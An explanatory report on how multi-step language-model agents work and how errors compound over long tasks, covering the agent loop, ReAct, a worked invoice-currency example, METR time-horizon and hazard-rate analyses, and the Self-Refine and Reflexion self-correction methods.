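# Error Compounding and Human Oversight in Multi-Step Language-Model Agents

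## How a multi-step language-model agent works

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model works through a task by choosing an action, receiving the result, and then choosing the next action until it stops. Programmers use agents to find and fix bugs in software, and software companies now offer them for office work such as processing invoices. A task can take dozens of actions, each building on earlier results, so an early mistake can affect the final result.

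### The model and the harness

A language model takes in text and produces more text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software converts the input text (the prompt) into tokens, which are whole numbers standing for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model generates new tokens one after another, and the software turns them back into text. The model only generates tokens, so it cannot open a file, look up an exchange rate or send money. In Codex it also carries nothing over from one call to the next, so the prompt for each decision must contain everything the model should consider.

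The harness is the software around the model that runs its actions, keeps its records and controls when it retries or stops. It gives the model a list of tools, such as a web search or an order database, with a description of the inputs each one accepts. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and fills in the inputs. The harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call.

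A step is one model decision and the action it leads to. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's steps, messages and tool results on one attempt at a task. The context is the text the model can read when it makes its next decision. The context holds the whole trajectory on a short task but may not on a long one, because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call. The harness has to shorten the record before it exceeds this limit.

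Resending the record at every step also costs money. If the first prompt has 1,000 tokens and each step adds another 1,000, the twentieth call sends 20,000 tokens, and all twenty calls send 210,000 in total. This total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Bolin explains that Codex starts each new prompt with an exact copy of the previous one, so the server can reuse its earlier computation and the cost of running the model grows linearly instead.

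Writers disagree on where the agent ends and the harness begins. Bolin uses "agent" for the harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, uses it for the model plus the prompting that turns its output into actions. The distinction matters for reliability because the survey reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. The survey also lists as an open problem how much of an agent's ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness. An agent's success rate therefore describes a particular combination of model and harness.

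### Reason, act, observe

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early formulation of the loop. It combined two existing approaches. In "chain-of-thought" prompting, models wrote out their reasoning but could not look anything up, while in other systems, models chose actions without writing out any reasoning.

In ReAct's notation, an agent at time *t* has a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), where each *o* is an observation and each *a* is an action. A policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), which in ReAct is the language model, gives the probability of each possible next action. ReAct expands the set of possible actions from *A*, what the agent can do in its environment, to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of all text.

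The model first writes a thought, which is an action drawn from *L*. A thought changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. It only lengthens the context, so that *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought). The model might use a thought to break the goal into parts, copy a figure from an earlier result or note that part of the job is finished.

Next the model acts. In the question-answering experiments, it had three possible actions: fetching the first five sentences of a named Wikipedia page, finding the next sentence on that page that contained a given string, and submitting an answer, which ended the task.

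The harness adds the result to the context as an observation, and the next round begins. Nothing in *c*ₜ marks an entry as right or wrong. A figure the model miscopied in a thought and a figure taken directly from a database both appear as text, and the model draws on both in its next decision.

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct with PaLM-540B, a Google model. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of games, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on more than one Wikipedia article, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for chain-of-thought, which uses reasoning alone. They also sorted the HotpotQA failures by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures under chain-of-thought and none under ReAct. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including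 loops in which the model repeated the same thought and action, and another 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful.

Researchers disagree about whether the interleaved thoughts account for ReAct's success. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, reran ALFWorld with altered versions of the worked examples in the ReAct prompt. When they gathered all the thoughts into one block at the start, three GPT models improved by 17 to 20 percentage points, while Claude Opus fell from 56.6% to 50%. When they replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase that contained no information about the task, the GPT models stayed within four points of their original scores or did better. Claude Opus fell to 30%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's general claim that the content of the thoughts hardly matters. Success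 rates dropped sharply when the examples showed a different task from the one the model had to do, and Verma and colleagues conclude that the scores depend mainly on how closely the examples resemble the task.

These experiments give no evidence against the rest of the loop, since every variant still acted and read the results. Current products also keep the three-part record. In Codex, for example, a round adds a reasoning item, a function call and a function-call output to the prompt, in that order.

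### An invoice with the wrong currency

A company that keeps its accounts in euros might have an agent handle supplier invoices. The agent takes 20 steps to read each invoice, match it to a purchase order, convert the amount and pay. The first 19 steps affect only the company's own records, which a clerk could correct later. Step 20 sends the payment, which the company cannot reverse.

An invoice from a supplier in Vancouver lists the amount due as "$12,400.00", meaning Canadian dollars. At step 4, the agent records the amount as US dollars. The trace below uses round exchange rates of €0.65 per Canadian dollar and €0.90 per US dollar, and omits steps that don't involve the amount.

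| Step | Action | Result in the trajectory | Result with the right currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Open the invoice | "Total due: $12,400.00" | The same |
| 4 | Record the total | 12,400.00 USD | 12,400.00 CAD |
| 7 | Compare with the purchase order | Amounts match | The same |
| 10 | Request the exchange rate to euros | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 11 | Convert | €11,160.00 | €8,060.00 |
| 15 | Compare with the €15,000 payment limit | Within the limit | The same |
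| 20 | Pay | Confirmation, €11,160.00 | Confirmation, €8,060.00 |

The company overpays by €3,100, and no error message appears. Every tool worked. The order system stores amounts without a currency, so the two numbers compared at step 7 were equal. The exchange-rate service returned the correct rate for US dollars. After step 4, the agent made no new mistakes, but its correct calculations used a wrong figure.

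The agent would have had a better chance of recovering if it had typed an order number that does not exist. The database would have returned an error, the error would have entered the context, and the agent could have taken it into account in its next decision. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's agent software, describes this kind of recovery. When the harness refuses a tool call, the refusal comes back as the tool's result, and the model typically tries another way or reports that it cannot proceed. A wrong currency that passes every check produces no error. The Vancouver address stays in the context for a while, so the agent might catch the mistake at step 9 or 14, but nothing in the loop makes it recheck the currency.

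A run's final status does not show whether the result is correct. Anthropic's software labels a run "success" when the model finishes the task normally, so the run that overpaid the invoice would get that label. Other labels mark runs that reached a limit on steps or spending, or that stopped because of a technical fault.

The remaining option is to undo the agent's mistake, but this does not work for a payment. According to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code saves a copy of a file before changing it so that the user can restore it. It cannot do this for actions on remote systems such as databases, and a bank transfer is also an action on a remote system.

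A commercial product already does some of this work. Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent (preview)* describes an agent that processes supplier invoices emailed as PDF files. The agent prepares a draft invoice for a person to review and approve, and it asks for help when, for instance, it cannot identify the supplier. Asking for help works as a safeguard only if the agent detects a problem, and the invoice agent detected none at step 4.

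### Four additions to the loop

Four additions to the basic loop became prominent in 2023, and each acts at a different point.

Self-reflection methods such as Reflexion and Self-Refine (both 2023) have a model criticise its own answer or failed attempt and then try again. This happens before the harness accepts the output as final.

Two kinds of multi-agent conversation drew attention in 2023. In CAMEL, agents with different roles talk through a task, while in other systems, agents answer the same question and then debate or vote. At the decision step, an exchange of messages or a vote replaces one model's choice.

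In tree search, prominent since Tree of Thoughts (2023), a model writes several candidate thoughts, scores them, continues from the best, and goes back when a line of reasoning fails. This happens during reasoning, before the agent acts in the outside world.

Libraries of reusable skills drew attention with Voyager (2023), an agent that played Minecraft and stored working procedures as code. An agent with such a library retrieves a stored skill into its context when a task needs it and saves a new skill after a success.

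None of these four methods is certain to catch the wrong currency. A model that criticises its own work has to reread the invoice, because its notes contain the same error, "12,400.00 USD". A second agent that receives only those notes would also need to check the invoice. A tree search that starts at step 10 explores different ways to convert the wrong amount. A stored skill would help if it compared the currency with the supplier's country, but a person or an earlier run would have had to add that check.

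### Long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory

Chen and colleagues distinguish three uses of the word "long" in writing about agents. A long task needs many decisions or actions in a row. Long context refers to how much text the model itself can read in one call. Long-term memory refers to whether the whole system keeps information from one step or session available in a later one.

A task can require many steps, a long context or memory without requiring the other two. The invoice task takes 20 steps but involves only a few pages of text. Finding one clause in a 400-page supply contract may take a single step but a very long context. An agent needs memory to know next month that the Vancouver supplier bills in Canadian dollars, even if the task has only three steps.

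A harness can fit a long task into a short context by summarising earlier steps, which developers call compaction. Both Codex and Claude Code do this automatically when the context nears its limit. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. The invoice agent could lose evidence in the same way. A summary written at step 12 might keep "12,400.00 USD" and drop the supplier's address, leaving nothing in the context to contradict the mistake.

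An agent can also keep track of a long task by rereading files. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an experiment in which Codex built a design tool from an empty folder, running for about 25 hours and using about 13 million tokens. The developer had put the specification, the plan and a running status report into files that the agent could reread, and credits these files with keeping the agent on course. This was one run on one project, and the developer says the result was not ready for production.

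The products carry over little from one task to the next. A new Claude Code session starts with an empty conversation, and the harness then loads a file of standing instructions and the opening part of a file of notes that Claude saved earlier. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a similar store of notes from past conversations in Codex, which is off by default. OpenAI advises users to keep any rule that must always apply in a separate instruction file. This is sensible because a mistaken note that the Vancouver supplier bills in US dollars would load as readily as a correct one.

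The 2023 additions have reached these products unevenly, and skills are the clearest example. OpenAI's *Customization* describes a skill as a folder with a file of written instructions and, if needed, scripts. Codex first loads only the skill's name and description, then reads the instructions when it selects the skill. When several agents work together, a main agent usually hands parts of the job to subagents. In Claude Code, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context and returns only a summary, so the main agent does not read the steps behind it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about these tools, noted in March that coding agents now widely support subagents.

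Anthropic describes Claude Code as working in a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying results. In programming, verifying often means running tests, whose results come from outside the model. Users can also fork a session, which copies the conversation so far into a new session and leaves the original unchanged. This resembles branching in a tree search, except that a person decides when to branch.

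## How errors build up over a long task

The invoice agent carried out 19 of its 20 steps correctly and still paid the wrong amount. A short formula estimates how often this happens from the length of the task and the agent's reliability at each step. Its assumptions don't hold for real agents, but it shows why small differences in reliability matter so much on long tasks and gives researchers a baseline to compare agents against.

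### The simplest model

The per-step success rate, *p*, is the probability that an agent gets a single step right. Suppose that *p* is the same at every step, that the outcome of one step does not affect the next, and that the agent never fixes a mistake, so a single error makes the task fail. The agent then gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, and *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ.

If *p* = 0.98, the invoice agent errs on one step in 50. It gets all 20 steps right with probability 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, so it mishandles about one invoice in three.

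The formula also works in reverse. The horizon length *H* is the number of steps an agent can complete without error at a stated probability *s*. Setting *p*ᴴ = *s* and taking logarithms gives *H* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

For *s* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.98, this is −0.693 / −0.0202, or about 34 steps. The table gives the results for other success rates.

| Per-step success rate | Chance of 20 correct steps | 50% horizon, in steps | 80% horizon, in steps |
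|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 7 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 14 | 4 |
| 0.98 | 67% | 34 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.995 | 90% | 138 | 45 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 693 | 223 |

When *p* is close to 1, ln(*p*) is approximately −(1 − *p*), and the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 / (1 − *p*). Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.91 adds less than one step, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds about 35.

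*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula from assumptions similar to those in a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The paper draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic. Doubling the horizon from 32 to 64 steps requires raising *p* by about one percentage point, and the next doubling requires about half a point. A test of single questions would therefore show progress levelling off while the length of task the model could finish kept doubling.

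A company that uses an agent to pay invoices needs a success rate well above 50%. If each invoice takes 20 steps, the agent must complete 99.95% of steps correctly, or make only one error in 2,000 steps, to process 99% of invoices correctly.

### Unequal steps and repaired mistakes

Some steps are much harder than others, so two agents with nearly the same average success rate per step can perform very differently on a longer task. Suppose the invoice agent succeeds 99.9% of the time on 19 routine steps but reads the currency correctly only 70% of the time. It gets 69% of invoices right, about the same as an agent that succeeds 98% of the time on every step. If the company adds 20 more routine steps, the uniform agent drops to 45%, while the agent with one weak step drops only to 67%.

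The formula also treats every error as fatal, although an agent can recover from a mistyped order number, and a spelling mistake in an internal note does no harm. If something catches and repairs half of an agent's errors, a per-step success rate of 98% effectively becomes 99%, and the horizon doubles.

Real agents do better than *p*ⁿ predicts because they recover from some errors and others are harmless. But an early mistake may make later steps more likely to fail, and then the formula overestimates the agent's chance of success.

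### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to test whether the success rate stays constant. To measure execution (how well a model carries out a plan) separately from planning, they gave the model the plan and all the facts it needed.

The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn it gets a word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct answers are 88 and 57. The researchers tested models from two families, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion), and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning.

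All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant per-turn success rate would have to be about 95.5% or lower to explain this. In both families, larger models went longer without errors than smaller ones, although they had no new facts to recall and no harder plan to follow.

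The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers or adding two numbers when either was the whole task. They had more trouble keeping a running total, and the most trouble when they also had to look up each number.

A wrong total affects every later total, so we'd expect fewer totals to be right as a run continues. The researchers therefore also scored each update separately. If a model's total was too high by 10 and it then added the next number correctly, the turn counted as correct. The accuracy of these updates still fell as the runs went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant *p*.

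The models might do worse simply because the context gets longer, or because it contains their own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers in the context with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which suggests that a longer context reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones.

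Larger models overcame the problem of length but not the effect of earlier errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors. Their accuracy still declined as the share of planted errors rose.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the way language models are trained causes this effect. A model learns to predict the text most likely to come next, and after a long series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. The experiment with planted errors shows that the effect exists but does not test this explanation.

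The result was different for "thinking" models, which developers train through reinforcement learning to write out extended reasoning before they answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. The training may explain this, because it rewards finishing the task rather than continuing the text. Another possible reason is that the test setup deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. The researchers also read the reasoning and found that it did not refer back to the models' earlier answers.

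That last finding limits what the result implies for the invoice agent. In the running-sum task, a model can ignore its old totals and add up the words again, because they are all still in the context. An agent about to pay an invoice at step 20 relies on the euro amount it calculated at step 11. If that amount is wrong, the agent carries the error into the payment unless it redoes the work.

Other remedies worked less well. Asking the Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Asking models to recheck their running total at each turn gave mixed results, partly because they made errors in the recheck. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this works because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, which is not true of the invoice task.

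To see whether the effect appears in more realistic work, the researchers searched another team's annotated failed runs for descriptions of agents repeating earlier mistakes until they failed the task. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (the game of household chores used to test ReAct) resembled self-conditioning. This is weaker evidence than the planted errors, because an agent might also repeat a mistake when the task is too hard for it. The researchers also acknowledge that judging whether a step was correct is subjective on these benchmarks.

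### Many steps in one turn

Reasoning before answering also lets a model do more within a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and found the largest number for which they returned the right sum at least 80% of the time. Without any written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six. The leading thinking models of 2025 managed far more:

| Model | Additions in one turn at 80% success |
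|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 additions, and Claude 4 Sonnet's to one in 1,900. Developers have since replaced that generation of models. The figures are also little guide to the absolute reliability of an office agent, because adding numbers from a list leaves no room for choosing the wrong tool or misreading an ambiguous document. The researchers describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world.

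### Time horizons and half-lives

Counting steps works when every step is the same size, but it is a poor way to compare agents on real tasks, because one agent may fix a software bug in 5 steps and another in 50. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, instead measures a task's length by how long a human takes to complete it.

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days.

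To calculate a horizon, researchers time people on each task where they can and estimate the time where they cannot. They run the agent on the same tasks several times and fit a curve of success against task length. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve is

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task that takes a human time *t*. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), so a shallow curve puts it far below the 50% horizon.

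METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of regularly updated results, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who already knew it would probably need less time.

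In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested a simple explanation for the shape of these results: an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured by the time a human would need for the task. This chance is called the hazard rate in survival analysis. A constant hazard rate is the *p*ⁿ model with minutes in place of steps, so success declines exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a half-life of two hours would complete a four-hour task 25% of the time and an eight-hour task about 6% of the time.

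Ord found that this curve, which has one adjustable number, fitted the data about as well as the original curve, which has two. It also predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32), the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

### Measured ratios

Later models fit that prediction less well. The table shows published horizons for five models, and its last column gives the 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord, those for o3 and GPT-5 from a forum post by tdko, *tdko's Shortform*, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), where the 80% value is implied but not stated.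 They are based on the larger set of tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | just over 1 h | about 0.1 |

From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, but the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes. Anyone who needs an agent to succeed 80% of the time would have seen almost no progress.

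A low ratio means the agent fails more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than it would at a constant failure rate. One natural interpretation is that agents are most likely to fail early, and those that get past the opening stages of a task have a good chance of finishing it.

### The case for a falling failure rate

Hamilton (2026) tested this reading with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis that allows the hazard rate to change:

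*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^κ).

The scale λ sets how long the agent typically lasts before failing, and the shape κ sets how the hazard rate changes over time. If κ = 1, the hazard rate is constant. If κ is above 1, it rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If κ is below 1, it falls.

Hamilton refitted the METR data and found κ below 1 for every model. κ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, compared with about 0.37 for humans. Newer and more capable models had lower failure rates overall, but κ showed no clear trend. He suggests that humans who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while AI models make random errors throughout. He also warns that the data are limited and that "human time" mixes the length of a task with its difficulty.

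This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), to abandon his earlier hypothesis. He writes that a curve with an extra adjustable number will always fit better, but he was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

With κ = 0.6, the Weibull curve gives an 80% horizon 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is closer to most of the measured ratios than the constant-rate model's figure. The choice of curve matters most when reliability has to be high. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, the constant-rate model gives a 99% horizon of 1 minute 44 seconds, while the Weibull curve gives about 6 seconds.

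There is not enough data to tell which curve is right. Hamilton's Weibull curve fit better for seven models and METR's curve for seven others. The two curves nearly coincide in the middle, where most of the information is, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR has about 230.

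### How firm the measurements are

METR has published several reasons to treat the horizons with caution, and some of them directly affect the ratios. Until March 2026, a mistake in its calculations made the fitted curves too shallow. According to METR, this generally lowered the 80% horizons, and it raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The first four ratios in the table predate the correction, so they are probably somewhat too low.

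Another problem is that the curve assumes a capable model almost never fails a very short task, when models occasionally do. A few such failures make the whole fit shallower. METR demonstrated this by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.2. A handful of failures on easy tasks therefore accounts for a large part of the gap between this model and the constant-rate prediction.

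Errors in the human times probably distort the ratio in the same direction. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though the uncertainty is very large.

The choice of tasks matters even more, and can move a 50% horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. No task in the set takes a human more than 30 hours. METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

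These results come from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ greatly. An agent with a 12-hour horizon on these tasks could still struggle to process an invoice that takes a person 20 minutes.

### What repeated runs reveal

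In the November preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) raises a more basic objection to the idea of a falling failure rate. Even a perfectly measured curve would not show that the rate falls, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

Suppose half of the invoice agent's invoices are tidy and half are messy. It succeeds on 99.9% of steps with the tidy ones and 95% of steps with the messy ones, and neither rate changes during a task. If each invoice takes 20 steps, the agent gets 98% of the tidy invoices and 36% of the messy ones right, or 67% overall. An agent that succeeded on 98% of steps with every invoice would also get 67% right.

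If the task grows to 40 steps, the uniform agent gets 45% of invoices right. The agent with mixed invoices gets 96% of the tidy ones and 13% of the messy ones right, or 54% overall. Its reliability on each kind of invoice never changes, but most of the messy invoices fail early, so those still correct in later steps are mainly tidy. Someone who saw only the overall figures would therefore conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it goes along.

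Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves the general result that any METR-style curve with a slope β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, and also from tasks in which the rate rises. A fitted κ below 1 therefore does not show whether the risk falls within a task.

METR's results for GPT-5 are good evidence that difficulty does vary this much. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If every task of that length carried the same risk of failure, GPT-5 would have sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on nearly all of them.

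Running the same task twice provides some of the missing information. The uniform agent has a 45% chance of getting the same 20-step invoice right twice. For the agent with mixed invoices, the chance is 54% on average, because a tidy invoice that succeeds once will probably succeed again. (The probability of succeeding on all of *k* attempts, called pass^*k*, is also a measure of reliability in its own right.)

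In both cases, the chance of two successes on a 20-step task equals the chance of one success on a 40-step task. This holds whenever each task has a constant failure rate, however much the tasks differ. If the risk falls during a task, the second 20 steps are safer than a fresh start, so a single task has to be more than twice as long to be as hard as two attempts at the shorter one. If the risk rises, a task less than twice as long is as hard as two attempts. Zhao uses this comparison to estimate from METR's records of individual runs whether the risk rises or falls.

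The estimates are evidence against a falling rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, two attempts at a task are about as hard as one attempt at a task 1.4 times as long, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 1.9. In the older METR data, the intervals for all five leading models are below 2, even when Zhao compares only runs launched at different times to exclude faults that affect a whole batch.

The newer data are less clear. When Zhao compares only runs from different batches, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends to 2.1, far enough to include a constant rate. When the analysis includes only tasks that people completed while being timed, none of the ten leading models shows a clearly rising rate. No model shows a clearly falling rate in the main analyses either, though Zhao notes that this isn't evidence that no model has one.

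The method also needs assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm. Repeated runs of a task must be independent, and the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. To draw conclusions about risk within a task, Zhao must also assume that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. Otherwise the results might only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for humans. The preprint is very recent. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code, and takes responsibility for having checked the results.

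Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths, run it repeatedly and plant errors along the way. The running-sum experiment already does much of this on a very simple task, where the risk rose in models that answered without thinking. An equivalent test would stop the invoice agent at steps 5, 10, 15 and 20 on the same invoices, and compare runs with and without a wrong currency planted at step 4.

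## Self-reflection: an agent that criticises and revises its own work

If the invoice agent had reread its work after step 4, it might have noticed that a supplier in Vancouver probably bills in Canadian dollars. Self-reflection methods add this kind of rereading to the agent's loop. The two best-known methods, Self-Refine and Reflexion, get their evidence of a mistake from different sources, and much of the later argument is about that difference.

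### Self-Refine: draft, critique, revise

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave one model three jobs, each with its own prompt:

1. Draft: the model reads the task *x* and writes a first answer, *y*₀.
2. Critique: the model reads the task and its latest answer, *y*ₜ, and writes feedback, *fb*ₜ. Worked examples in the prompt show feedback that points to a particular phrase or line and proposes a concrete change.
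3. Revise: the model reads the task with all the earlier answers and critiques, and writes a new answer, *y*ₜ₊₁.

The harness repeats critique and revision until the critique contains a signal to stop, such as a high enough score, or until it reaches a fixed limit. The limit was four rounds in the experiments, so a full run could take nine model calls instead of one. The model's own critique is the only sign that an answer is wrong, because no information about correctness comes from outside.

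The gains were large on tasks without a single right answer. When GPT-4 wrote replies in a dialogue, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the revised version 74.6% of the time and the original 25.4%. Revision also raised the share of required concepts that the model worked into a sentence from 15% to 45%, and the share of programs it sped up from 27% to 36%.

On school maths problems, accuracy rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed this small gain to the critiques, because ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. When they told the models which answers were wrong and let them revise only those, GPT-3.5 improved by 4.8 percentage points, compared with no improvement otherwise. They also examined 35 failed revisions of maths and code. In 61% the critique proposed an unsuitable fix, in 33% it misidentified where the error was, and in only 6% did the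 model revise incorrectly after a good critique.

### Reflexion: attempt, feedback, lesson

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to whole attempts at a task. The agent makes an attempt, using the ReAct loop if the task has many steps. An evaluator, which may be a program or a model, scores the trajectory. After a failure, the model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier lessons, and writes a short lesson about what went wrong and what to do instead. The harness stores the lesson, resets the environment and starts a new attempt with the lesson in the context. This continues until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. The memory usually holds one to three lessons, and the model's weights do not change.

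In one game of ALFWorld, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found the mug, looked for the lamp in the wrong place and failed. It concluded that it should have found the lamp first, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt it went straight to desk 1 and finished the task.

The signal that triggered a lesson varied from task to task:

| Task | Evidence of failure | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
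|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 games | A rule that flags repeated actions or more than 30 actions | About 75% | 97%, over 12 rounds of attempts |
| HotpotQA, 100 questions | Comparison with the correct answer | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval, short Python programs | Tests that the model wrote and the harness ran | 80% | 91% |
| MBPP, short Python programs | Tests that the model wrote and the harness ran | 80% | 77% |

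In the ALFWorld figure, a game counts as solved if any attempt succeeded. The invoice agent could retry only the 19 steps before the payment.

The two programming results differ because the model's own tests were less reliable on MBPP than on HumanEval. Of the programs that passed those tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The agent stops revising once a program passes, so it left these errors uncorrected.

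Shinn and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 50 hard Rust programming problems with parts of the method removed. It solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with full Reflexion. When it wrote lessons but had no tests to run, it solved 52%, because it could not tell when a program was already correct and broke some working programs by continuing to edit them. When it had tests but wrote no lessons, it solved 60%. The 52% and 68% results each differ from the single-attempt result by only four problems, but later experiments repeatedly found the problem that appeared here without tests.

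Reflexion did not improve the agent's performance on WebShop, an online shopping benchmark. The researchers stopped after four rounds of attempts because the agent showed no sign of improving and its lessons were unhelpful.

### When revision helps

A revision can repair a wrong step or spoil a right one. Suppose a step is right with probability *p*. A checker reviews it, and the review leads to a repair of a wrong step with probability *c* and to the spoiling of a right step with probability *f*. The step is then right after revision if it was right and survived, or was wrong and got repaired:

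*p*′ = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*.

This exceeds *p* only if the repairs outnumber the spoiled steps, so (1 − *p*)*c* > *pf*, or

*f* < *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

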